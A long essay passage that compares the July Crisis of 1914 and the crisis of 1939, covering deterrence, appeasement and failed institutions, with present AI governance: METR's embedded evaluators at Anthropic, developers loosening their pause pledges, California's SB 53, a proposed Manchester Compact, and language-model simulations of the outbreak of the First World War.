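The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

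The arrangement's first large product shows how much the right to redact matters. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and list, in general terms, what was missing.

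METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who sees only the conclusion has to trust METR's choice among them. British ministers were in a similar position in 1936, when they received a casualty forecast but could not easily examine its assumptions about German bombers. The company has a fair reason for secrecy, since publishing the methods could speed up the race it wants to slow. Government specialists with security clearance could read the full version without that risk.

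In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff, was too close socially to the people it would be checking, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote in September, a month before the terms came out. The ban on vetoes meets part of his criticism, but the company can still end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners.

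The rules for embedded evaluation have also not been written yet. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

On the transfer test, secrecy between departments did some harm in 1914, and a similar situation exists now because AI companies know much more about their models than any government does. Embedded evaluators are a promising partial remedy, since they can learn what a company knows and sometimes help it learn more. But Bethmann knew about Belgium and did nothing, and an evaluator's finding will be just as useless if it goes to an official with neither the power nor the wish to act.

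### When a company should keep a finding secret

Some findings should reach only a few people at first. If an AI company's unreleased model found a weakness in the encryption that protects bank payments and hospital records, publishing the method would help attackers before anyone could repair the systems.

The company could instead report the finding to the agency that defends the country's networks, and tell the public only that users should move to a newer standard. The agency could then check it and repair the most sensitive systems first.

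Such secrecy would be much better justified than the secrecy about Liège, because the company would be telling officials who could do something about the danger, whereas Moltke kept his plan from the man responsible for German policy.

But other governments, and the banks and hospitals that run the affected systems, would have to act on an assurance they could not check. They would know to hurry but not which systems to fix first. The secret might not last either, because a rival's model could find the same weakness, and the rival might not tell anyone.

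## Threats and promises the other side did not believe

Banks and hospitals that receive a secret warning about their encryption have to decide whether to trust it. Governments had to make the same decision about one another's threats and promises in 1914 and 1939. In both crises Britain told Germany that it was likely to fight, and Germany went ahead.

### When a commitment is credible

A threat or promise is credible if the other side believes the government making it is able and willing to carry it out. Thomas Schelling stressed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that deterrence also needs an assurance that those who comply will be spared, because a man who expects you to shoot him whether or not he takes another step has no reason to stop.

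How firmly an opponent must believe a threat for it to deter him depends on what he wants. In the invented example used earlier to separate miscalculation from accepted risk, the leader who valued general war at −50 held back once he put its chance above 1 in 6, so even a threat he mostly doubted could stop him. The leader who valued general war at 12 would attack even if he were certain the threat would be carried out.

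Commitments can fail for several reasons.

| Weakness | What the opponent may conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | What he plans to do may not count | Grey's statements about Belgium |
| Lateness | He has gone too far to turn back | Grey's warning on 29 July 1914, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war |
| Lack of means | He can bear the punishment | The British guarantee to Poland |
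| A record of retreat | The other side will give way again | Britain and France after Munich |

Political scientists disagree about how much a state's past retreats affect whether others believe its threats. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat mainly by the other side's present power and interests, and little by its past behaviour. Hitler's speech to his commanders on 22 August 1939 partly supports Press. Hitler said he had seen his opponents at Munich, where they had backed down, but he spent more of the speech on Britain's shortage of guns and divisions.

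### What Grey told Berlin

Grey spoke to the German ambassador, Lichnowsky, on 6 July 1914 and to the Russian ambassador two days later. He told them how much the thought of a general war alarmed him, and he urged Russia to reassure Germany. In *Long shadow of war*, Otte (2015) regards these talks as an early, indirect intervention.

On 9 July Grey told Lichnowsky that Britain would in no case be on the side of the aggressor. *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War* (Mombauer, 2016) counts this among several early warnings. The warning was weak because it left open who the aggressor would be. Later in the month, Bethmann took care to let Russia mobilise first.

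On 26 July King George V talked to Prince Henry, Wilhelm's brother, who reported to Berlin that Britain would stay neutral. When Grey's sharper warning arrived, Wilhelm complained that it contradicted what the king had said.

Grey gave that warning on 29 July, after a Cabinet meeting. According to the journal of Harcourt, the colonial secretary, reproduced in Young's *Lewis Harcourt's Journal of the 1914 War Crisis*, Grey proposed telling the German ambassador, Lichnowsky, not to assume that Britain would stay out, and the French ambassador, Paul Cambon, not to assume that it would come in. That afternoon Grey told Lichnowsky that if France became involved, Germany should not expect Britain to stand aside. Lichnowsky answered that he had always reported as much to Berlin, according to *Prince Lichownowsky's Reply to Sir Edward Grey*.

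Harcourt also recorded that Grey was being so careful because the Russians said Britain could prevent a European war by promising to support France, while the Germans said it could do so by promising not to. The political scientist Timothy Crawford calls Britain's approach "pivotal deterrence", in which a country in the middle keeps both sides guessing, so that each fears fighting without its help or against it. But this works only if both sides care enough about what that country does.

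On 31 July Grey made a more precise offer. If Germany made a reasonable proposal and Russia and France rejected it, he said, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. Otherwise, if France became involved, "we should be drawn in". *A Popular History of The Great War* prints the telegram in which he described this offer. It combined a threat with an assurance, as Schelling would later recommend, but it came on the day Russia's general mobilisation took effect.

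Grey was vaguer about Belgium. On 1 August he told Lichnowsky that Germany's failure to promise to respect Belgian neutrality was "a matter of very great regret", a mild phrase that did not threaten war.

Grey could hardly have said more on the Cabinet's behalf. On 27 July Harcourt counted eleven ministers, including himself, who would break up the government rather than join a European war. On the morning of 2 August he and Lloyd George told Asquith that they spoke for eight to ten colleagues who would not fight for Belgium. That afternoon Harcourt's group agreed that a German march through Belgium would not justify war, though a lasting occupation might. The Cabinet did allow Grey to promise that the navy would stop a German attack on the French coast, and one minister, John Burns, resigned over it. Britain went to war on 4 August.

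German leaders who doubted that Britain would fight over Belgium agreed with nearly half of the British Cabinet. Mombauer points out that the German government did not know the Cabinet was split and believed Grey's warning of 29 July.

### Whether an earlier warning would have restrained Germany

In his memoirs Lloyd George blamed Grey for the war. If Grey had told Germany in time under what conditions Britain would fight, he wrote, "the issue would have been different". But Lloyd George was a poor witness on this point, because he was one of the ministers who made an earlier warning impossible. Harcourt thought him belligerent on 27 July but found him "in full flight" to the peace party two days later.

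Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, has a better claim to have seen the opportunity. On 25 July he wrote that Germany might still hesitate if it feared that Britain would fight beside France and Russia, but he had changed his mind by the 31st.

Some evidence suggests that a warning could work. On 3 December 1912, during the quarrel over Serbia that followed the First Balkan War, Lord Haldane, the Lord Chancellor, told Lichnowsky on Grey's behalf that Britain could not allow Germany to crush France. In the discussion that Cambridge University Press published, Röhl argues that this threat made Germany withdraw the support it had promised Austria-Hungary, which then decided not to attack Serbia. But Röhl also believes that Germany only postponed the war until it was better prepared, which would mean that the threat delayed the war by about a year and a half.

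Events on the night of 29 July 1914 provide more direct evidence. Grey's warning reached Berlin that evening, and within hours Bethmann telegraphed Vienna that Germany would not be dragged into a world war by an ally that ignored its advice. He pressed the Austrians to accept mediation, but suspended the pressure the following night. Trachtenberg thinks the news of Russia's partial mobilisation, which also arrived on the evening of the 29th, did more than Grey's warning to change Bethmann's mind. Even if the warning was the main cause, its effect lasted about a day.

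Mombauer concludes that the German leaders would have liked Britain to stay neutral, but that Grey's attitude made no difference to their resolve to go ahead. Jack Levy, who took part in the same discussion as Röhl, suggests one reason, though he is not certain of it. Bethmann and the Kaiser knew that Britain would not let Germany crush France, but they expected it to enter the war too late to prevent that.

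Britain's small army made this expectation more reasonable. In 1911 Wilhelm had asked what use 50,000 British troops would be on a continent whose armies numbered millions. A British naval blockade would do great harm in a long war, but a government hoping to beat France in six weeks could discount it. So a clearer statement of British intentions would have solved only part of the problem, because Germany could still have expected British intervention to matter little in a short war.

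British diplomacy might have been better directed at Austria-Hungary. Otte criticises Grey for assuming that only Berlin could restrain Vienna and for never making a habit of talking to the Austrians directly. However, the leaders in Vienna were the most determined to go to war with Serbia.

Grey feared that a firm promise to France and Russia would make them more reckless. Otte doubts that Britain had much influence either way, because Sazonov pressed for mobilisation while expecting Britain to stay out. If so, British support did not embolden him, and a threat to withhold it would not have held him back. But Otte thinks a blunt warning to Berlin could have ended any chance of joint mediation and pushed Germany into a preventive war.

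A British warning to Germany would have had the best chance of working before 23 July, when Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum. Vienna had not yet committed itself in public, and Bethmann could have changed course without humiliating his ally. But the Cabinet did not discuss the crisis until the 24th, and it would not have approved such a warning. Grey could have bluffed, and Berlin might have believed him for a while. At best, this would probably have brought a delay, as in 1912, and perhaps given Austria-Hungary time to accept a smaller success over Serbia.

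### Appeasement and the Munich Agreement

Britain warned Germany in May 1938, with bad results. On the weekend of 21 May, reports of German troops massing near the border led Czechoslovakia to call up reservists, and Britain and France cautioned Berlin. Hitler had not been about to attack, but foreign newspapers reported that he had backed down. This infuriated him, and on 30 May he signed a directive declaring his "unalterable decision" to smash Czechoslovakia in the near future, with preparations to be complete by 1 October.

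In August Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, a conservative opponent of Hitler, came to London to ask for a public threat that would help the German generals resist him. Chamberlain compared Kleist to the Jacobites, the exiles who had tried to persuade France to overthrow King William III, and thought he should discount much of what Kleist said.

On 27 September 1938 Sir Horace Wilson told Hitler that if France fought for Czechoslovakia, Britain would feel obliged to support the French. Britain mobilised its fleet that night. The next day Hitler called off his own mobilisation and agreed to a conference. He gave up the war he had planned but gained the Sudetenland, so nobody can tell how much the threat and the offer of territory each contributed, or whether the threat would have worked alone.

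Whether Munich was foolish depends partly on what British leaders were trying to achieve. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (Ripsman and Levy, 2008) argues that they understood the Nazi menace and used appeasement to delay a war that they did not expect concessions to prevent. They thought that the balance of power had shifted in Germany's favour by 1936 and that rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade. In the usual account, by contrast, wishful thinking led them to believe that Hitler had limited aims and would keep his word.

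The air force is good evidence for this view. In September 1938 most British fighter squadrons still flew biplanes. A year later most had Hurricanes or Spitfires, and a chain of radar stations covered much of the coast. The Chiefs of Staff had advised that if Britain had to fight, it should fight later.

Some of what Chamberlain said and did is hard to reconcile with the view that he was buying time to rearm. After his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that here was a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word. After Munich, he resisted calls for a ministry of supply to speed up rearmament. *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s* (Barros, Imlay and colleagues, 2009) continued the argument. The government may have been both hoping for peace and buying time, because a cabinet can include some ministers who hope for peace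 and others who want another year to build aircraft.

Delay also helped Germany, which took over the Czech arms factories and no longer had to face an army that could field more than a million men. Hitler could not see the motive for giving way, because a government that does so to gain time looks the same to its opponent as one that has become afraid to fight. Nor can the government explain its motive without revealing its plan.

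### Why the guarantee to Poland failed

Chamberlain's guarantee of 31 March 1939 was much clearer than anything Grey had said, but it promised to defend Poland's independence, which, *The Times* pointed out the next day, did not mean defending every inch of its frontiers. Hitler was demanding Danzig, a largely German city under the protection of the League of Nations. A protocol to the treaty of 25 August explicitly covered Danzig, but it was secret, so it could not deter him.

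Britain and France's lack of means to help Poland was a much larger problem. The Chiefs of Staff had told ministers that the two countries could give Poland no direct help by land, sea or air, and that Poland would have to wait for them to win the war. Poland asked Britain for about £60 million in credit that summer and received £8 million. In May General Gamelin promised that France would attack Germany with most of its forces about two weeks after mobilising. In September the French army advanced a few kilometres into the Saar and then withdrew.

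Only the Soviet Union could have sent a large army to Poland's defence. Lloyd George told the Commons on 3 April that without Russian help Britain was walking into a trap. Two weeks later the Soviet government proposed an alliance with Britain and France, and the British government took three weeks to reply. The British military mission went to Leningrad on a slow merchant ship, and its head, Admiral Reginald Drax, arrived without written authority to sign anything.

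On 14 August Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet defence commissar, asked whether the Red Army could cross Poland to reach the Germans. The Poles refused because they feared that Soviet troops would never leave. The Soviet invasion of 17 September showed that this fear was reasonable. The guarantee had also weakened Britain's bargaining position. Stalin already knew that a German attack on Poland would probably bring Britain and France into the war, so he had less need to make concessions for their help and could ask Hitler for a better offer.

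The guarantee may even have led Hitler to turn to force sooner. On 25 March he told Brauchitsch, the army's commander, that he did not want to settle the Danzig question by force, because this would push Poland towards Britain. On 3 April, three days after the guarantee, the high command ordered the armed forces to be ready to attack Poland at any time from 1 September. But Poland had rejected Germany's demands on 26 March, which gave Hitler another reason to use force.

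On 22 August 1939, Chamberlain wrote to Hitler that some people believed a clearer British position during the July Crisis would have prevented the catastrophe of 1914. Whether or not they were right, he added, "on this occasion there shall be no such tragic misunderstanding". The British ambassador delivered the letter the next day.

This was close to a test of Lloyd George's theory. Britain stated its position clearly, as Grey had not in 1914, and Germany attacked Poland nine days later. The test was imperfect, because Britain had given way at Munich and still could not protect Poland. Of the things Britain lacked, an alliance with the Soviet Union was the most likely to have changed Hitler's mind, since his pact with Stalin reassured him so much. Better wording would have done very little to deter him, because he wanted a war with Poland and was willing to risk a larger one.

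### The deterrence and spiral models

People usually learn restraint from 1914, because frightened governments provoked one another into a war, but firmness from the 1930s, because concessions encouraged an aggressor. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis explained why these lessons conflict by setting out two models of how wars begin.

In the deterrence model, the opponent wants to expand and is looking for weakness. If the defender makes a concession, the opponent learns that it can safely demand more, so the defender has to show that it will fight, even over something small. In the spiral model, the opponent mainly wants to be safe. It sees the defender's new weapons and threats as preparations for an attack, and arms in response. The defender knows that its own intentions are peaceful, so it takes this as proof of aggression, and both sides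 end up less secure than before.

Some invented chances of war show why neither policy is always safer.

| What the opponent wants | Chance of war after a firm threat | Chance of war after concessions |
|---|---|---|
| To expand, if the price is low | 30% | 60% |
| To be safe from attack | 40% | 10% |
| To fight | 90% | 90% |

Suppose that the opponent is either expansionist, with probability *p*, or frightened. The chance of war is

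0.3*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 − 0.1*p*

after a threat, and

0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.5*p*

after concessions. A threat is safer when *p* is above 1 in 2. Two sensible ministers who agree on everything in the table can still recommend opposite policies if one puts *p* at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. Against an opponent who wants to fight, neither policy prevents the war, and the defender should spend its effort on allies and weapons.

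The spiral model does not fit Hitler, because no assurance about Germany's safety would have satisfied him. Germany in 1914 is harder to classify. Its leaders feared Russia, which favors a policy of restraint toward Germany, but some of them also hoped to break up the Entente or win a war while they could. Lebow (2018), in *Lessons of World War I*, argues that recent research on 1914 creates serious problems for deterrence theory. Leaders exaggerated their own ability to control risks. They also exaggerated their opponents' freedom to choose, as the Stanford study had found. Such leaders are likely to take even a defensive threat as a sign that the other side has deliberately chosen war.

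The choice between firmness and restraint depends on what the opponent wants, and decisive evidence of that tends to come late. Germany's occupation of Prague in March 1939 convinced British opinion of Hitler's aims, but by then Czechoslovakia could no longer help fight Germany. Earlier signs had been ambiguous. Germany had some claim to equal treatment after Versailles, and the Sudetenland was mainly German-speaking, so a cautious nationalist might have made Hitler's first demands too.

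A government that cannot wait for proof of a rival's aims can choose measures that are useful whether the rival is aggressive or frightened. Fighters and radar protect a country without threatening its neighbour's cities, so they don't tempt an aggressor or much alarm a frightened rival. An offer like Grey's on 31 July is also useful in both cases, because a frightened opponent has a reason to accept it, and an opponent who refuses a reasonable settlement reveals something about his aims.

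### AI companies' pledges to stop

Frontier developers have made a different kind of commitment by promising to restrain themselves. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

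Several developers have since loosened such promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In May 2025, about a week before first applying its stricter ASL-3 protections, Anthropic removed some sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves those protections had to stop. In February 2026, as *Time* reported, it dropped its central pledge to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

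The companies have a serious argument for these changes, since a less careful rival may overtake a developer that stops alone. But conditional promises of this kind do very little to determine whether the companies will stop. If two companies each promise to stop unless the other continues, they keep their promises whether both stop or both continue.

The timing of the revisions also matters. A company gives up nothing by promising to stop while the threshold is far away. If it rewrites the promise as the threshold gets close, competitors and governments have a reason to expect another revision. Press would advise them to look at the company's present interests instead, but that leads to the same forecast, because a model is probably worth more the closer it is to the threshold.

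| Who might enforce a pledge | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company's managers and board | Nearly everything | Stop the work, at the company's own expense |
| Embedded evaluators, such as METR's team at Anthropic | What their access allows | Publish conclusions, after any redactions |
| Competitors | Mainly released models | Abandon their own pledges |
| Governments | What companies report or the law requires | Fine or forbid, if a law gives them the power |

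An episode in 2025 shows how little may happen when a company is accused of breaking a commitment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without the safety report that usually accompanied such a model, and published one some weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping its promises, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

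California went further in September 2025 with SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so openly withdrawing a promise costs less than secretly breaking it.

The lesson about credibility only partly passes the first question of the transfer test, because clearer threats would probably have delayed war in 1914 but did not prevent it in 1939. The same weaknesses exist now, particularly vague thresholds and a record of backing down. Whether greater credibility would work still depends on what the other party wants. A developer that races because it fears its rivals could welcome binding rules, but one that races for the rewards of winning would need to face a penalty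 larger than those rewards, and $1 million is far too small.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will put AI at the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and will seek a "Manchester Compact" there. The compact's core principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

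The proposal has four guardrails.

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham was responding to a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. The prime minister reads part of the letter aloud in the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models, that this appears to be speeding up development, and that nobody knows how far it will go.

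As a commitment, the proposal is so far closer to Grey's statements than to Chamberlain's guarantee, because it does not say which act by a developer would cross the line, who would decide or what would happen next. The compact asks developers only to be "quick". The same announcement is more exact about a British cyber security bill, under which operators of essential services must report serious attacks within 24 hours and face tougher fines if they cut corners.

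Burnham's proposal was days old in early December, and the AI Security Institute had promised to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Some vagueness is normal before negotiations, when a precise text might deter governments, but it would be a serious fault in the final agreement.

The institute is the obvious candidate to check for breaches, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to companies and to other countries. But he only asked companies to be transparent, and an inspector who needs the developer's permission will have trouble finding what the developer wants to hide. Inspectors would need access to models before release, because a company can use AI to build its next model entirely in-house.

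It is less clear who would act on what they found. The G20 includes the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, but it works by consensus and cannot punish a member. Its existing agreement on AI is even weaker, a set of objectives that companies and research institutions support voluntarily through an "AI Prosperity Compact" (G20 Research Group, 2026).

Individual governments could supply the missing penalty. Britain, for example, could announce that it would bar from public contracts any developer that broke the compact. Developers would ask whether a British government would really switch off a model that its hospitals and tax offices used every day. To be believed, ministers would need to have a replacement ready before they made the threat.

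## Whether different institutions would have prevented the wars

Burnham's compact assumes that an agreement made in calm conditions would restrain governments and companies when something goes wrong. The world wars provide some evidence about this, but only through a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The powers had no standing council in July 1914, so the argument that one would have kept the peace relies on events that never took place.

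### Testing a claim about events that never happened

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, who edited *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), advised changing as little of the real past as possible when asking what might have happened. A counterfactual claim is easier to check when records can support or contradict each step from the change to its supposed result, and when similar cases show what usually happens with and without the factor being changed.

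If someone had told Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver about the new route, one instruction would have changed, and every army, treaty and minister would have stayed the same. The next few weeks are fairly easy to imagine, because Vienna would have had only a failed bomb attack to protest rather than an assassination. But so much could have happened by 1916 that nobody can say whether Europe would still have been at peace.

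Adding a United Nations to the world of 1914 is a much larger change. Governments would have had to want such a body, pay for it and accept its rules, and governments willing to do that might have settled the quarrel over Serbia without it. If war were avoided in this counterfactual, the reason might therefore be the governments' attitudes rather than the institution.

### Four crises that did not become general wars

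In *First World War*, the historian William Mulligan asks why a general war did not break out much earlier if Europe was so militarised. The great powers had been at peace with one another in Europe for more than forty years, despite four serious crises in the last decade before the war.

| Crisis | The quarrel | How it ended | Did the powers hold a conference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | Germany challenged France's growing control of Morocco | France kept most of its position, and Germany found itself almost alone | Yes, at Algeciras in Spain, more than nine months after the crisis began |
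| 1908–09 | Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia | Russia and Serbia accepted the annexation after Germany demanded a plain answer | No, although Russia asked for one |
| 1911 | Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir in Morocco | Germany accepted French control of Morocco in return for land in central Africa | No, France and Germany bargained directly |
| 1912–13 | Serbia and its allies defeated the Ottoman Empire, and Austria-Hungary refused to let Serbia have a port on the Adriatic | The powers created Albania, and Serbia and Montenegro withdrew from it under threat | Yes, their ambassadors met in London from December 1912 |

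All four crises ended without a general war, but only two involved a conference. Peace in 1909 depended on the weakness of Russia's army, which had not recovered from its defeat by Japan four years earlier. That settlement is a poor model because it left Russian ministers determined not to give way again.

Jack Levy and Mulligan compared the July Crisis with its predecessors in *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021). They argued that slow-changing causes such as nationalism or a militaristic culture could not explain why a general war began in 1914 and not earlier, but that the balance of power in the Balkans had changed quickly. Serbia had grown, and Austria-Hungary's position looked worse after each crisis. The assassination also removed Franz Ferdinand, the most powerful opponent in Vienna of a war with Serbia. In 1913 he had resisted Conrad's demands for war, partly because he feared that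 fighting Russia could bring down both monarchies.

This explanation is persuasive because it identifies differences between 1913 and 1914. It also suggests how the earlier settlements did harm. In October 1913 Serbian troops were still in parts of Albania, against the decision of the powers. Austria-Hungary sent an ultimatum giving Serbia eight days to leave, and Serbia withdrew. Berchtold could reasonably conclude from this that threats worked faster than conferences.

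Luck may also explain part of the difference. A scholar interviewed by the Illinois News Bureau compared the crises to games of chicken, in which governments tried to keep the peace by going almost to the brink of war, and said that this sometimes fails. He thought slightly different decisions at any of several points would have prevented the war.

If each crisis carried a 20 per cent chance of general war, Europe would have a 41 per cent chance of getting through four of them peacefully (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41) and a 33 per cent chance of getting through all five. Four peaceful endings in a row would therefore be unremarkable, even though every crisis was dangerous. An institution that halved the risk in each crisis would raise the chance of getting through all five to 59 per cent. It would have been well worth having, although nobody could have promised that it would prevent a war in any particular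 year.

The calculation treats the crises as independent, which they were not. Russia's humiliation in 1909 and Serbia's gains in 1913 both made the next crisis harder to settle. An institution that settled one crisis in a way that left a country resentful might have lowered the risk of war that year and raised it later.

### Places to consult in 1914

Gavin's comparison of railways with cyber weapons led him to study the politics of 1914, and he was struck by how "under-institutionalized" Europe was. Armies could move much faster than before, but governments' ability to share information and deliberate on it had not kept pace. Rivals had few opportunities to explain their intentions or negotiate a stand-down. Allies, and different parts of the same government, often did not know one another's plans.

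He named three modern institutions that might have helped: the United Nations for rivals, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) for allies, and the American National Security Council for the ministers and soldiers of one country. He argued that such institutions might have kept tension from turning into a war between the great powers, even if they left its causes in place.

The case for better consultation within governments is fairly strong, since Moltke's staff had hidden the Liège schedule from the chancellor. A German security council with the right to read war plans would have been a small change, because Britain already had its Committee of Imperial Defence. But the British committee left its largest question unanswered in 1911, so having such a body does not guarantee that a government will use it well.

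It is harder to say whether more consultation between allies would have helped, because allies can encourage one another as well as restrain one another. Conrad and Moltke had never properly agreed who would do what against Russia, and each expected more help from the other than he received. More consultation would have exposed this and might have made both of them more cautious. Germany had also restrained Austria-Hungary in 1912–13. But at the most important meeting between allies in July 1914, Wilhelm gave the Austro-Hungarian ambassador the blank cheque.

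Gavin's argument is weakest when applied to rival powers, because they already had a forum for talks. The ambassadors who had negotiated over Albania in 1912 and 1913 were all still in London in July 1914, and Grey's proposed conference would have brought three of them together with him. Grey needed only consent, not a new building or treaty, and Austria-Hungary refused.

A smaller counterfactual fits these facts better than a United Nations. The ambassadors could have agreed, when they stopped meeting in August 1913, that they would reassemble within two days whenever a great power sent an ultimatum to a Balkan state, and that no army would move while they met. The other powers learned the terms of the Austro-Hungarian ultimatum on 24 July 1914. Under such an agreement, the ambassadors would have met by the 26th, and Germany would have had to support or oppose an extension of the deadline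 in front of the other powers. Russia would have had a way to help Serbia without mobilising.

Austria-Hungary might have refused to sign such a rule, or broken it, since its ministers had written the ultimatum so that Serbia would reject it. But even a delay of three or four days would have mattered that week, because Wilhelm would have had time to act on Serbia's reply before any declaration of war. If the ambassadors had been meeting, his officials would have found it much harder to water down his wish to stop.

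### The League of Nations and the crisis of 1939

The founders of the League of Nations, the international organisation set up after the First World War, tried to write a rule of this kind. If a dispute was likely to cause a rupture, members promised to submit it to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and not to go to war until three months after the decision. Since the Council had six months to report, a dispute could take nine months to reach the point that Austria-Hungary and Serbia had reached in forty-eight hours.

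The delay worked at least once. In October 1925 Greek troops invaded Bulgaria after a shooting at the frontier. The Council told both sides to stop, and Greece withdrew within days and later paid compensation. Greece was a small country, though, and the great powers on the Council agreed with one another. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the League sent a commission of inquiry that took about a year to report. Japan rejected the findings and left the League. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, members imposed economic sanctions but kept selling Italy oil.

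By 1939 the League had lost most of the members it needed to restrain. Germany had announced its departure in October 1933 and Italy in December 1937. The United States had never joined. Poland did not ask the Council to take up its dispute with Germany. The League still had a high commissioner in Danzig, Carl Burckhardt, and Hitler had him flown to Berchtesgaden on 11 August for a talk, but it changed nothing.

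Governments had other channels. Chamberlain met Hitler three times in September 1938. In August 1939 Henderson saw Hitler repeatedly, and Birger Dahlerus, a Swedish businessman whom Göring trusted, flew between Berlin and London with messages. On 31 August Benito Mussolini, the Italian dictator, proposed a conference for 5 September, but Germany invaded Poland the next morning.

Set against Gavin's three kinds of consultation, the two crises look very different.

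| Who needed to consult | July 1914 | August 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Ambassadors were available, but no rule made anyone use them | Rivals talked almost daily, and Germany had left the League |
| Allies | Germany and Austria-Hungary had not agreed a plan against Russia | British and French staffs had planned together since the spring, but had no agreement with the Soviet Union |
| Ministers and soldiers | The German chancellor did not know the army's timetable | Britain's Chiefs of Staff advised the cabinet, while Hitler's cabinet no longer met |

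Consultation was better in 1939 than in 1914 in almost every respect, but war still came. This does not refute Gavin, who was writing about a crisis in which several leaders hesitated, but it does show a limit to his remedy. Hitler was afraid that somebody would offer to mediate, so he would have refused talks in a new forum too. He had also shut down the consultation inside his own government that a national security council is supposed to provide.

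A stronger League of Nations, with the United States as a member and firm Soviet support, might have deterred Hitler. But the deterrent would have been an overwhelming alliance, which the governments concerned could have formed without a League if they had been willing. The peace between the great powers since 1945 does not settle whether institutions prevent such wars either, because nuclear weapons arrived at the same time as the United Nations.

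### Students as the leaders of 1914

Nobody can test an institution on the real July Crisis, so some researchers have tried to simulate it. In *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I*, Hermann and Hermann (1967) described two games they ran at Northwestern University in the summer of 1961. They adapted the Inter-Nation Simulation, in which players divide their country's resources among weapons, consumer goods and industry while negotiating with one another.

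Students led five nations with disguised names. They received an invented international history, policy statements, and diplomatic messages. The researchers had rewritten the messages from real 1914 correspondence in the Stanford group's collection. They also prepared personality sketches of the leaders from biographies and memoirs. Afterwards, coders measured how hostile and how strong the players considered one another, so the researchers could compare the students with the statesmen.

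The comparison found some resemblances, but they were fragile. One relationship in the 1914 documents was statistically significant for the five countries in the game, but not after another researcher, Dina Zinnes, added Serbia. The students' maps of which nations in their imaginary world felt close or distant gave ambiguous results. The Hermanns warned that two runs could only illustrate what a larger programme might do. Even if a coin toss decided each game, two games would end the same way half the time.

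The disguise did not fully work either. Most players ticked several past events on a questionnaire about what the game resembled, and 1914 was a common choice. Six of the nine messengers who carried notes between the teams also recognised the 1914 crisis. Near the end of one game, a messenger apparently mentioned the likeness to some players. Players who recognise the crisis may try to avoid a war, or may start one because it seems to fit the story.

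Some design decisions could have biased the game's outcome. Conrad got a place beside Berchtold partly because more had been written about him than about his colleagues. The game could have gone quite differently with the more cautious Tisza in his place. The simulation also had no geography, so it had no equivalent of the war plan that sent an army through Belgium and did so much to widen the real conflict.

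### Language models as the great powers

*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to do the same with language models. A model played each of eight countries, using a profile of that country's leadership, forces, resources, history, policy and public mood. In every round the models could wait, mobilise, declare war, send messages, or propose alliances, non-intervention treaties and peace agreements. A second model checked each country's moves for basic errors. The researchers changed the countries' names and some of the facts to make the models less likely to reproduce the historical record.

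The researchers tried GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, all of which are now several generations old. Only GPT-4 played sensibly. The other two produced oddities such as a British declaration of war on France. They then used GPT-4 to test other opening events in place of the assassination.

| Opening event | Runs | Runs that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| The assassination of the archduke | 7 | 7 |
| Austro-Hungarian and Russian troops fight over the Dardanelles | 3 | 2 |
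| Germany sinks a British ship, killing ten | 3 | 1 |
| Nothing special | 3 | 0 |

In the simulation runs without a triggering incident, all eight countries mobilised by the fifth round, but none attacked. Hua and colleagues compared this result to a cold war. They concluded that a war like the First World War was bound to come eventually, because minor incidents are inevitable.

Their own results do not support this, and neither do the four real crises before 1914. The countries stayed at peace in two of the three runs with the naval incident, and in one exchange Germany agreed to talks mediated by the United States.

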